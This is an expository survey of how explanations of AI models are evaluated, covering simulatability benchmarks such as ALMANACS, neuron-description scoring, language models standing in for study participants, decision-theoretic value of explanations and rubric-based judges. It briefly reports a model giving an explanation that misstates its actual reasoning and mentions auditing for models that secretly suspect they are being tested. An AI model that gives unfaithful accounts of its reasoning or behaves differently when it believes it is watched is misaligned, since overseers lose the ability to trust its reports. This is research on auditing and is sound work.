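For example, an invented template might ask whether to hire an applicant with a certain qualification and a certain drawback. Suppose the drawbacks in the training questions are a late arrival and a two-year gap in employment, while the drawback in a test question is a dismissal for lying. The model's answers to the training questions would be of little use in predicting its answer to the test question. An explanation that correctly states that the model gives more weight to honesty than to experience would help.

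The questions have no objectively right answers. If they were about calculus, an "explanation" that taught calculus would help GPT-4 predict any model that usually gets calculus right, without revealing anything about the model. As in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, GPT-4 never sees an explanation of the answer it has to predict.

Like DoX, ALMANACS can compare different types of explanation because it takes them all as text, and in both cases converting an explanation to text loses information. In ALMANACS, an attribution becomes a list of the 25 most important words or parts of words, so a poor score may be due more to the list than to the attribution.

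### The scoring rule

The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If y is the model's probability of saying yes and p is GPT-4's prediction, the score for one question is:

KL = y × ln(y / p) + (1 − y) × ln[(1 − y) / (1 − p)]

A perfect prediction scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Suppose the model says yes to a test question with a probability of 0.8.

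| What GPT-4 has read | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Explanations from method A | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Explanations from method B | 0.2 | 0.83 |

Method A helps, while method B is worse than nothing. The benchmark averages these scores over all the test questions.

### No method beat the control

Mills and colleagues tested four explanation methods on two small models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna. One method used counterfactuals, which were similar training questions that the model had answered differently. Another used free-text explanations, which were the model's own step-by-step reasoning. The other two were attribution methods: integrated gradients and attention, which shows the words a model weights most heavily in its final layer.

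| What GPT-4 has read | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the methods consistently improved on the control. Counterfactuals came closest. They helped most clearly on Flan-Alpaca's sycophancy questions, where they reduced the score from 0.19 to 0.15. Vicuna's own reasoning did worse than the control on average only because of one topic, situational awareness, where it raised the score from 0.12 to 0.27. Without that topic, the two averages would be about the same.

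To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, the researchers replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula that gave each placeholder a weight, and wrote explanations they knew to be true. A vague description of the formula reduced the score from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better), and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation, at least of something simple.

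### Ten people and 400 hours

Ten people also spent 40 hours each making predictions for 375 of the questions, and no method clearly helped them overall either. Mills and colleagues count this as support for the benchmark, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 would rank explanations as people do, because there was no clear ranking to reproduce. On hiring decisions, the model's own reasoning and the lists of important words helped people but not GPT-4.

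GPT-4 also predicted the answers better than people did in almost every comparison. It may have learned so much from the ten examples that the explanations added little. Mills and colleagues conclude that ALMANACS is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to rate a useless one as useful. Missing a useful explanation is the worse error when the benchmark is used to filter explanations before a user study.

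ALMANACS calls human evaluation the gold standard and says the benchmark is meant "to supplement, but not to replace" it. Unlike people, the benchmark can score thousands of versions of a method while a developer is still adjusting the settings.

### Simulatability tests of newer models

Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna are tiny by current standards, and explanations from more capable models do better in at least some tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its judgement of a case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

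The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11–37%. The average gain varied with the subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

Some explanations misled the readers. In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

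These results don't carry over to every task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arose in ordinary use. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. It could use one of three tools that turn a model's internal activity into text or labelled features.

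None of the tools improved the reader model's predictions, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely included a claim that the first caused the second. One tool's outputs included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour, and tested the explanations on five readers of different abilities. The explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. Whether a benchmark rates these explanations as better or worse than none therefore depends on the ability of its reader. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the dependence on the explainee, since language models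 differ from one another too.

### The same explanations for people and models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared human and machine readers more directly. They asked models yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning, then varied the questions. The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the new versions with and without seeing its explanations.

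The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that may well be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, though these averages also include explanations by two other models. The language models could apparently decline to guess, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often.

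On the questions that people also answered, the machine reader's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Participants' comments show one way explanations misled them. One participant correctly predicted that the model would not call police work dangerous, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that the model would.

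### Scoring explanations of neurons

The same idea can test explanations of a model's parts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and had it briefly describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted the neuron's activity, from 0 to 10, on each word of other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Suppose the description is "words about finance" and the text is "The bank raised rates". If GPT-4 predicts 0, 9, 2 and 9, and the real values are 0, 8, 1 and 6, the score is 0.98. OpenAI's summary of the work reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, far more than people could check, and says that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people.

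Later work has made these scores look less trustworthy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons. Predictions from the descriptions that a neuron would be active were right 64% of the time and covered only half of the cases in which it was active. The paper also found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions suggested. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in scores comes from choices about how to run the scoring.

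Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a problem with a popular variant of the test. In this variant, a language model is given a text with some words marked and decides whether they fit the description of a neuron or feature. Texts in which the neuron or feature was inactive happened to have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given the number to expect in the inactive texts, was 97% accurate, compared with 84% for the language models, which read the descriptions.

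Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings were wrong. But a score of 84% is not evidence of a good description if a program can score higher without reading the description. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. The control in ALMANACS has a similar purpose.

### Language models as study participants

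ALMANACS needs only a reader that makes good predictions, but other researchers want one that reacts as people do. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici, Miller and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment on explanations, using seven language models in place of human participants. The best models reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical results. They did best when predicting an AI system's output and worst when reporting their confidence.

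*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five studies for 14 newer models. The tasks included improving a classifier, learning from explanations and deciding when to rely on an AI's advice. The models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer models were not always better, as Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 0.61.

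The average is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, so a random order would correlate positively with the human order half the time. In a fourth study, about changes that would reverse a loan refusal, Kenny and colleagues counted a model as agreeing with people if it was less willing to make bigger changes. They attribute the human result to Tominaga and colleagues, who reported no such correlation.

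Kenny and colleagues do explain when a substitute can get the order right despite getting the numbers wrong. Its error may be large, as long as it is similar for both explanations:

|error for A − error for B| < |human result for A − human result for B|

In one of the five studies, people who learned from counterfactuals later answered 63.6% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for people who learned from causal explanations. If a language model used in place of people scores 10 points too high with both types, counterfactuals still rank first. If it scores 10 points too high with counterfactuals and 13 too high with causal explanations, its scores are 73.6% and 74.4%, and the ranking is reversed. Language models are therefore most reliable as substitutes for people when the differences between explanations are large, and a fairly small study with people would also detect those differences.

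An indexed metric would ideally simulate a particular kind of reader, such as a nurse or a first-time borrower. There is little evidence that language models can do this. Kenny and colleagues warn that running a model many times does not reproduce the differences between people. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues usually got results further from the human ones when they treated each run as a separate participant than when they averaged the runs. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that 216 people disagreed about explanations significantly more than 14 language models did.

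XAI-Arena showed that giving a model a role changes its ratings, but not that the new ratings match those of real people in that role.

### When the reader really is a model

A language model may also benefit from an explanation that no person could use. Mills and colleagues point out that a method could simply copy the explained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which would allow perfect predictions but give people almost no understanding. They therefore wanted a reader that benefits only from explanations people can read, but choosing GPT-4 doesn't guarantee this. A long list of numbers or an ambiguous word may confuse people but not a language model, and the explanation would then get too high a score.

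The objection is much weaker if the explanation is meant for a language model. Developers already use AI agents to look for hidden behaviour in other models, and these agents read the outputs of tools like those Karvonen and colleagues tested. Testing whether a tool improves such an agent's predictions is then close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, except that the user is a machine. A program is also more likely than a person to read descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

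The test task still has to match what the explanations will be used for. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of a changed prompt has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can run the model can simply try the prompt. They want tools for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model secretly suspected that it was being tested. Their comparison of strong and weak readers also shows that a result for one agent may not hold for its successor, but repeating the test with a new agent is much easier than recruiting a new group of people.

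## Scoring an explanation by the decision it improves

People usually want an explanation for more than predicting a model's next answer. A doctor wants to treat a patient well, and a rejected applicant wants a loan. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should name the decision an explanation is meant to help with and measure how much it improves people's decisions. Liao and colleagues would weight a list of qualities according to how the explanation will be used. Guo and colleagues' proposal needs no such list, because an explanation's compactness or completeness matters only if it changes how well the decision turns out.

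### Turning a use into a decision problem

The proposal uses statistical decision theory, which describes any choice under uncertainty with the same few components. The state is what the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease. The signal is the information they have when they decide, which can include the patient's record, an AI's output and an explanation. They choose an action, and each combination of action and state has a numerical payoff. The evaluator also needs to know how often each signal occurs with each state, and usually estimates this from past cases.

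Guo and colleagues describe several uses of explanations in these terms.

| Use | Unknown state | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | Whether the patient has the disease | Do a biopsy or not | 0 for a biopsy that finds the disease, −100 for a needless biopsy, −10 for no biopsy |
| Loan refusal | How far a changed application would be from the desired output | Choose what to change | Minus the square of that distance |
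| Fake reviews | Whether a review is genuine | Flag it or not | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Model audit | Whether a language model was trained on toxic comments | Flag it or not | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| House prices | The price a house will sell for | Estimate the price | Minus the percentage error |

Whether an explanation improves a decision depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs in the first row, a doctor should do a biopsy only if the probability of disease is above 90%, because at that point the biopsy's 10% risk of losing 100 is as bad as the certain loss of 10 from not doing one. But with these payoffs, missing a disease is no worse than leaving a healthy patient alone. If the loss from a missed disease were 200, the threshold would fall to 31%. An explanation that raises the doctor's estimate from 20% to 50% would then lead to a biopsy, though it wouldn't change the decision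 under the original payoffs.

The loan applicant's payoff is also incomplete because it ignores how hard the changes are to make. The researchers mention an alternative in which the applicant sees several options and decides whether any is worth the effort.

### The ideal user

Once someone has specified the decision, a program can calculate how well an ideal user would do. This user knows how often each signal occurs with each state, works out the probability of each state from the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If V is the signal, s the state, a the action and u the payoff, the ideal user's average payoff is:

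R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

The value of an explanation to this user is the difference it makes:

Value = R(other information and explanation) − R(other information alone)

Suppose an AI gives advice that is right 80% of the time. A user can follow the advice, which scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or check the case personally. Checking scores 0.7 on average for an expert and 0.25 for a lay user, and these averages are the same whether the advice is right or wrong. Without an explanation, both users should always follow the advice, which scores 0.80 on average.

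Now add an explanation that shows a warning sign in 90% of the cases where the advice is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. Out of 100 cases:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Chance that the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| No warning sign | 72 | 2 | 97% |

When there is no warning sign, both users should still follow the advice. When there is one, following the advice has an average payoff of only 0.31. The expert should then check instead, which raises the expert's overall average payoff to 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.902, so the explanation is worth about 0.10 to the expert. Checking yields the lay user only 0.25, less than the 0.31 from following the advice, so the lay user should ignore the warning and gains nothing from the explanation.

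The explanation, the model and the cases are the same for both users, but the explanation's value differs because only the expert can take a better action when the sign appears. A program can still calculate both values exactly, given what each user's checks are worth, without asking either user for an opinion.

More expertise doesn't always make the explanation more valuable. The explanation is worth most, about 0.13, to someone whose own check yields 0.80, the same as the advice. A specialist whose check yields 0.95 would hardly use the AI and gains only 0.02.

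### A user who has already seen everything

In the invented example, the users see the warning sign only because the explanation shows it to them. Many real explanations contain nothing that was not already in front of the user. Guo and colleagues prove that if an explanation is calculated from the input and the model's output, an ideal user who has both gains nothing from it:

R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output)

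A feature attribution for a loan decision, for instance, is a function of the application and the decision. An ideal user who has read the application could work out anything the attribution reveals about the applicant. So if such explanations help people, it is because people don't make ideal use of the information they have.

The proof assumes that the model is fixed and known. That is reasonable when the state is a patient's disease or a house's price, but less so in an audit, where the unknown state is a fact about the model. An explanation based on the model's internal activity may then contain information found in neither the input nor the output, so even an ideal user could learn from it.

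Because the value of an explanation to a fully informed ideal user is usually zero, the researchers define three other quantities:

- The theoretic value is how much the ideal user gains from seeing the input, compared with making the same best decision in every case.
- The potential complementary value is how much the ideal user gains from the input when they already have a person's judgement of each case.
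- The behavioural value is how much real people's average payoff changes when they receive the explanation.

Guo and colleagues calculated the first two for house prices in Ames, Iowa. The input was the year a house was built, its number of bedrooms and its exterior material. Knowing these reduced the ideal user's average error by 24.2 percentage points, compared with making the same best guess for every house. When the ideal user also had a person's estimate, the input reduced the error by only 9 points.

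The researchers conclude that the estimates already contained much of the information in the input. This was bound to happen, because a formula standing in for people produced the estimates by adding up the same three features, with weights fitted to real sale prices. The figures illustrate the calculation but don't measure how much home buyers or estate agents could gain from an explanation.

The calculation also confirmed the proof. SHAP explanations provided no information beyond what was in the input, but they did add information when only the model's output was available. So a program can still rank explanations for an ideal user who doesn't see the whole input, like the users in the invented example.

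### What the ideal user says about real ones

The formula for an explanation's theoretic value doesn't include the explanation, so SHAP, LIME and a random heatmap all have the same theoretic value for the same task. Hullman makes this point in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, describing the upper limit as a property of the task, not of the method.

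The limit is useful because nobody with the same information as the ideal user can do better on average. If an experiment finds that an explanation barely helps, researchers can check whether there was much room for improvement. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic and complementary values before testing an explanation on people, and choosing another task if either is low. However, calculating the complementary value requires collecting some people's unaided judgements first. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also wanted a filter before the user study, but they would use it to discard explanations rather than tasks.

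The limit is on how well people can perform, so a real expert can improve by more than the ideal one. In the invented example, the ideal expert improves from 0.80 to 0.902, a gain of 0.102. A real expert who distrusts the AI and checks every case starts at 0.70, and could gain 0.202 if the explanation persuaded them to follow the advice when there is no warning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value for this reason. Their filter could therefore reject a task on which explanations would help people a lot, although simply telling them to follow the AI might be enough in such cases.

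The limit also fails if people know something the ideal user doesn't. For example, a doctor may notice shortness of breath that isn't in the patient's medical record.

Images and long texts also make the ideal user's performance hard to estimate. If every X-ray in the data is different, each one occurs with only one outcome, and the calculation would wrongly show that the ideal user can diagnose every patient perfectly. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar signals until the ideal user's decisions work nearly as well on new cases as on old ones. But the resulting limit applies to people who see the grouped signals, so participants who see the original X-rays might exceed it because they have more information.

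### Blackwell's theorem

The expert and the lay user value the same explanation differently, but they could still agree on which of two explanations is better. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows when all rational users would agree on which of any two signals about an unknown state is better. Guo and colleagues use it to prove that the fully informed ideal user gains nothing.

The theorem depends on garbling, which means adding noise to a signal without knowing the state. Suppose explanation A is the one described above, and explanation C is a copy of A that hides each warning sign if a coin lands heads. Anyone who has A could produce C with a coin, so C is a garbling of A. In general, one signal is at least as good as another for every rational user if and only if garbling the first can produce the second. A rational user here is anyone who reasons like the ideal user, whatever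 their possible actions and payoffs.

One direction is easy because a user with A can always toss the coin and act as if they had C, so having A can't leave them worse off. The other direction is harder. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proves it for two possible states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) includes a more general proof.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* writes garbling as the multiplication of two tables of probabilities. For A and C, with a row for wrong advice and a row for right advice, and a column for a warning and a column for none, this is:

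[0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9] × [0.5 0.5; 0 1] = [0.45 0.55; 0.05 0.95]

The first table is A, the second is the coin and the third is C.

Now add an invented explanation B, which never gives a false alarm but catches only half of the wrong advice.

| Explanation | Warns when advice is wrong | Warns when advice is right | Expert's payoff | Lay user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
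| A | 90% | 10% | 0.902 | 0.80 |
| B | 50% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.825 |
| C | 45% | 5% | 0.851 | 0.80 |

The expert should choose A, because it catches more of the wrong advice and false alarms do little harm to someone who can check well. The lay user should choose B, because its warnings are always right and even a poor check is better than following advice that is certainly wrong. Since the two users should choose differently, Blackwell's theorem implies that neither explanation is a garbling of the other.

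A signal with two possible outcomes leaves a rational user with one of two estimates of the chance that the advice is right. These are 31% or 97% for A, 0% or 89% for B, and 31% or 87% for C. One such signal is at least as good as another for every user if its lower estimate is at least as low and its higher estimate is at least as high. By this test, A and B are both at least as good as C. The test doesn't rank A against B, because A's higher estimate is above B's but B's lower estimate is below A's.

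Blackwell's ordering ranks explanations without assuming a particular receiver or payoff, as a general benchmark was supposed to do. It works like the Pareto fronts that Schuff and colleagues proposed, with every possible rational user as a separate score. But it leaves many pairs unranked. Blackwell gives an example with more than two possible states in which an arbitrarily small change can make two rankable signals unrankable.

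An incomplete ranking can still have a best option. In another of his examples, a statistician wants to know whether two characteristics are linked in a population, and can sample from people who have the first characteristic, lack the first, have the second, or lack the second. Sampling from the smallest of these four groups is best whatever the statistician will do with the answer, and sampling from people outside that group is worst. The other two options usually can't be ranked against each other.

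Replacing the incomplete ranking with a single number doesn't solve the problem, because two signals can get the same score and still differ in how much they improve a decision. QuantEcon describes two signals that have the same mutual information with the state, the measure Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used for fidelity. The first sometimes rules a possibility out, and the second sometimes confirms it. A person who would act differently only if the possibility became very unlikely gains 0.05 from the first signal and nothing from the second. A person who would act differently only if its probability reached 60% gains 0.05 from the first and 0.10 from the second.

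The ranking also assumes that users don't already know part of what an explanation contains. Blackwell shows that a better signal remains better when users add other information that is independent of it. But a user who has already noticed A's warning sign learns nothing from A, and may learn more from a weaker sign that they had missed. Miller's Challenger example is a case of this.

### People who don't reason ideally

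Real users can do worse with an explanation that would not harm an ideal user. If the lay user in the example checks the case whenever the warning sign appears, their average payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.785. The mistake is understandable because most advice with a warning sign is wrong. An expert who overlooks the signs gains nothing. The value calculated for an ideal user would therefore be too high for both.

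Guo and colleagues describe two reasons people may not make the best decision. Some misjudge the probabilities, and an explanation can help them if it is easier to interpret than the raw input. Others judge the probabilities correctly but don't consistently choose the best action. They may benefit from comparing the features the model used with those they would have used, because this helps them decide when to trust its output.

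People who know nothing about the subject can't make that comparison. A list of important features gives them no reason to trust or doubt the AI, so they would need something more direct, such as the probability that its output is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

A program could calculate an explanation's value for these imperfect users too, but only if someone first measured how large and how frequent their mistakes are. The more direct method is to give the explanation to some people and not to others, then compare how well they decide. This measures the behavioural value, which can be negative. Because the experiment scores decisions rather than opinions, it also avoids the problem that people may prefer explanations that help them less.

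Such an experiment can still go wrong if participants solve a different problem from the one the researchers intended. Hullman reports that studies often give people one scoring rule, or none, but analyse the results with another. In the biopsy example, a doctor who tries to be right as often as possible will biopsy whenever disease is more likely than not. If the researchers then apply the original payoffs, with their threshold of 90%, the doctor will seem to do far too many biopsies, however good the explanations were.

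The audit example used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the auditor instead of human participants. Qwen read a text, another model's continuation of it and descriptions of one to five features of that model's internal activity, then judged whether the other model was toxic. This method has the same weakness as ALMANACS, because an explanation that helps Qwen may not help a human auditor.

Related research uses the value of information to design explanations as well as evaluate them. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests drawing attention to information that the AI's predictions already reflect but people's decisions don't. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested a version of SHAP that highlights information about the state rather than only about the AI's prediction, and found that people did better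 with it than with an existing kind of explanation. However, the experiment gave the human and the AI complementary information by design, and the paper calls for tests in real deployments.

### Decisions that are hard to price

Some uses of explanations are difficult to express as payoffs. According to Zerilli (2022), most research on explainable AI treats explanations as a way for the people affected by an automated decision to assess whether it was justified. Part of this use can be expressed as a payoff. Suppose that 10% of a bank's refusals are mistakes, that appealing subtracts 1 from the applicant's payoff, and that a successful appeal adds 5. Without an explanation, appealing lowers the payoff by 0.5 on average. If the explanation mentions a missed payment that the applicant doesn't remember, and this raises the chance of a mistake to 50%, appealing raises the payoff by 1.5 on average.

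But these are the applicant's payoffs. The bank may regard every appeal as a cost, and would then give the same explanation a negative value. A regulator might value appeals because they make the bank more careful with future customers, which is not part of the applicant's decision. We can use decision theory to calculate the explanation's value to each of them, but not to choose whose value the benchmark should use.

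An explanation may also be valuable when it doesn't improve a decision. Robinson (2024), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, argues that explanations are usually a means of understanding, challenging and improving decisions, but that in some cases, such as end-of-life care, giving one is a sign of respect. The score could include a payoff for respect, but there is no obvious way to decide how large it should be.

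A reader of Hullman's blog post offers a harder case. An AI advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. The explanation may make her indignant enough to enrol anyway. It would then have made her decision worse, as measured by her expected regret, but withholding it would be wrong. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly. The paper includes the caveat that decision theory is a poor guide when past data don't predict the future well, as when an investor chooses between unusual start-ups.

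## Rubrics and automated judges checked by people

Even when people can't agree on payoffs, researchers can list what a good explanation must do and check whether a given explanation does it. Both people and a language model can do the checking, and comparing their judgments shows which parts can be left to the model.

### Goodness and satisfaction

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish two measures, goodness and satisfaction. Goodness is a judgement of the explanation itself, which someone can make before any user has seen it. Researchers who didn't build the system should make this judgement, using a checklist. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after receiving explanations of it, which they report on a rating scale.

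In the later version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), each list has seven statements, and most appear on both lists in nearly the same words. Both cover whether the explanation is detailed and complete and whether it shows how to use the system. Only the satisfaction scale mentions the user's goals.

The checklist depends more on context than the definition of goodness suggests. For example, an engineer might tick the statement that the explanation "helps me know how to use" the system when a first-time user would not. The researchers themselves point out a different weakness in the satisfaction scale, which is that people can feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is patchy or wrong.

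Dodge and Burnett (2020) criticise both approaches in *We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates*. They count any test on users with a task as a measure of "satisfaction", and they consider such tests noisy. In one of their experiments, people predicted an AI's next action at 14 points. Some predictions were so easy that everyone got them right, even without an explanation, and others were so hard that hardly anyone did, so these points were little use for judging the explanations. Participants also saw only 14 decisions in two hours, by an AI that had trained for 30,000 episodes.

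Dodge and Burnett would rather judge templates, which are fixed texts with blanks that software fills in for each case. One of their templates explained predictions about reoffending by counting similar people in the training data. A person labelled as likely to reoffend could be told that 80 people matched them and that 20 of these (25%) reoffended, which is evidence against the prediction. Such cases are rare, so a user study might never include one, but a program can fill in the template for every case in the test data and count those where the explanation contradicts the prediction.

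A designer could hide the contradiction by mentioning only the 20 people who reoffended. Dodge and Burnett think most people would consider this a worse explanation, but they know of no way to measure how much worse. They complain that researchers discussing goodness lack the vocabulary to describe what a design choice gains and loses.

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) ranks explanations on seven levels by how much they help users make sense of a system. A heat map is at level 1 because it shows only which parts of the input the model used. Examples of the model's mistakes are at level 3, its decision rules at level 4, and tools for exploring what would happen with a different input at level 6. By design, the scale doesn't account for the different needs of different groups, so a higher level isn't necessarily better for, say, a rejected applicant with only a few minutes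 to read.

### Rubrik's Cube

Teachers have a similar problem when they mark essays, and many use rubrics, which are sets of criteria with definitions and often examples of good and bad work. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) built a rubric for explanations by following published advice on designing rubrics for education. They collected 26 qualities from earlier research, kept seven and added one of their own. They dropped clarity because the definitions they found were too vague, and fidelity because it applies only to explanations of how an AI model works.

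The rubric has three types of explanation, each of which adds requirements to the one before.

| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A decision and a reason | It is grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent |
| Justification | Evidence as well | The evidence is also plausible |
| Argument | Emotional language, or words such as "undeniably", as well | The writer's attitude is also clear |

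Evaluators first specify the task, the audience and the goal, so the rubric is an indexed metric. The task might be, for example, to tell an applicant why a bank refused a loan. Evaluators then answer yes-or-no questions, starting with those about the commentary, and stop at the first failure.

| Explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Your debts are too high. | No type, because it doesn't state the decision |
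| The bank refused the loan because your debts are too high. | Good commentary |
| The bank refused the loan because your debts are too high. You owe €9,000 and earn €25,000 a year. | Good justification |
| You applied for a loan. The bank refused the loan because your debts are too high. You owe €9,000 and earn €25,000 a year. | Bad commentary, because the first sentence is unnecessary |

The last explanation contains the same evidence as the third, but the evaluation ends before that evidence is scored, which is a severe penalty for five harmless words. A much worse fault would go unpenalized because the rubric doesn't cover faithfulness. If the model had actually refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, all four results would be the same.

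Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tested the rubric on explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grades. Seven people and six language models wrote about 26,000 explanations. Two human experts and GPT-4o judged 920 of them, and GPT-4o alone judged another 4,140.

The experts' agreement was 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.88 for the individual criteria, where 1 is perfect. These scores make the agreement look stronger than it was, because the researchers designed a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. For instance, if one expert chooses commentary and the other justification, they still get 67%. One expert labelled 422 explanations as arguments and the other only 221. Based on their totals for each type, they chose the same type for at most 78% of the explanations.

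The language model Command R+ labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications, yet its agreement with the experts on explanation types was 0.83, almost as high as GPT-4o's 0.84. Anyone checking an automated judge should therefore compare it with one that always gives the same answer. The researchers added a second measure that penalises overuse of one label, on which GPT-4o came first with 0.48 and Command R+ came last with 0.35.

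They also guarded against models' tendency to favour their own writing by having GPT-4o answer only the individual yes-or-no questions, rather than judge whether an explanation was good overall. Based on those answers, GPT-4o's own explanations counted as bad about as often as other models' explanations did.

Few explanations were bad, and most of the bad ones were commentaries. Language models' bad explanations nearly always failed on conciseness (97% for open models and 99% for closed ones), while people's more often failed on coherence or, among the language professionals, on grammar.

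The finding about conciseness arises partly because the rubric doesn't test whether explanations are faithful. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so the models had few other ways to fail. The rubric also penalises repeating the text of the chosen answer, though this repetition might help a reader who can't see the question.

### ExCritique

In interviews for *ExCritique*, nine researchers and practitioners described how they evaluate explanations. All nine said automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. The five at large technology companies said such judges were almost always the default for free text, because they need results quickly and human ratings are rarely feasible. One professor has people rate a small part of the data and compares their ratings with the automatic scores.

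They didn't think there was a single definition of a good explanation. One said it "depends on the task that we are trying to accomplish", although five considered factual accuracy a useful measure. They also found scores hard to interpret, and one wanted any scoring system to explain how it arrived at its scores.

The ExCritique tool, a response to these complaints, displays scores for thousands of explanations by models that answer questions about pictures. Users can pick out unusual combinations of scores, then open an explanation to see the picture and the steps behind each score. The table shows the three scores for a question about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The model answered that the animals benefit each other, but the right answer was that they compete.

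| Score (0–1) | What it measures | Cow and sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | The share of the explanation's claims that another model confirms from the picture | 0.33 |
| Contrastiveness | Support for the model's answer, as a share of the support for all the possible answers | 0.48 |
| Concept attribution | The share of relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions | 1.00 |

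The contrastiveness score comes close to measuring how well an explanation answers Miller's contrastive question, because a multiple-choice question lists the foils. Here a program estimated the explanation's support for the model's answer at 0.915 and for the rival answer, competition, at 0.995, so the score is 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48. This score is useful because it shows that the explanation supports the rival answer slightly more. The perfect score for concept attribution means only that the explanation mentions both animals. The low score for visual fidelity is partly unfair, because a picture can't confirm general knowledge about grazing. The average of the three scores, 0.60, would not show any of these problems.

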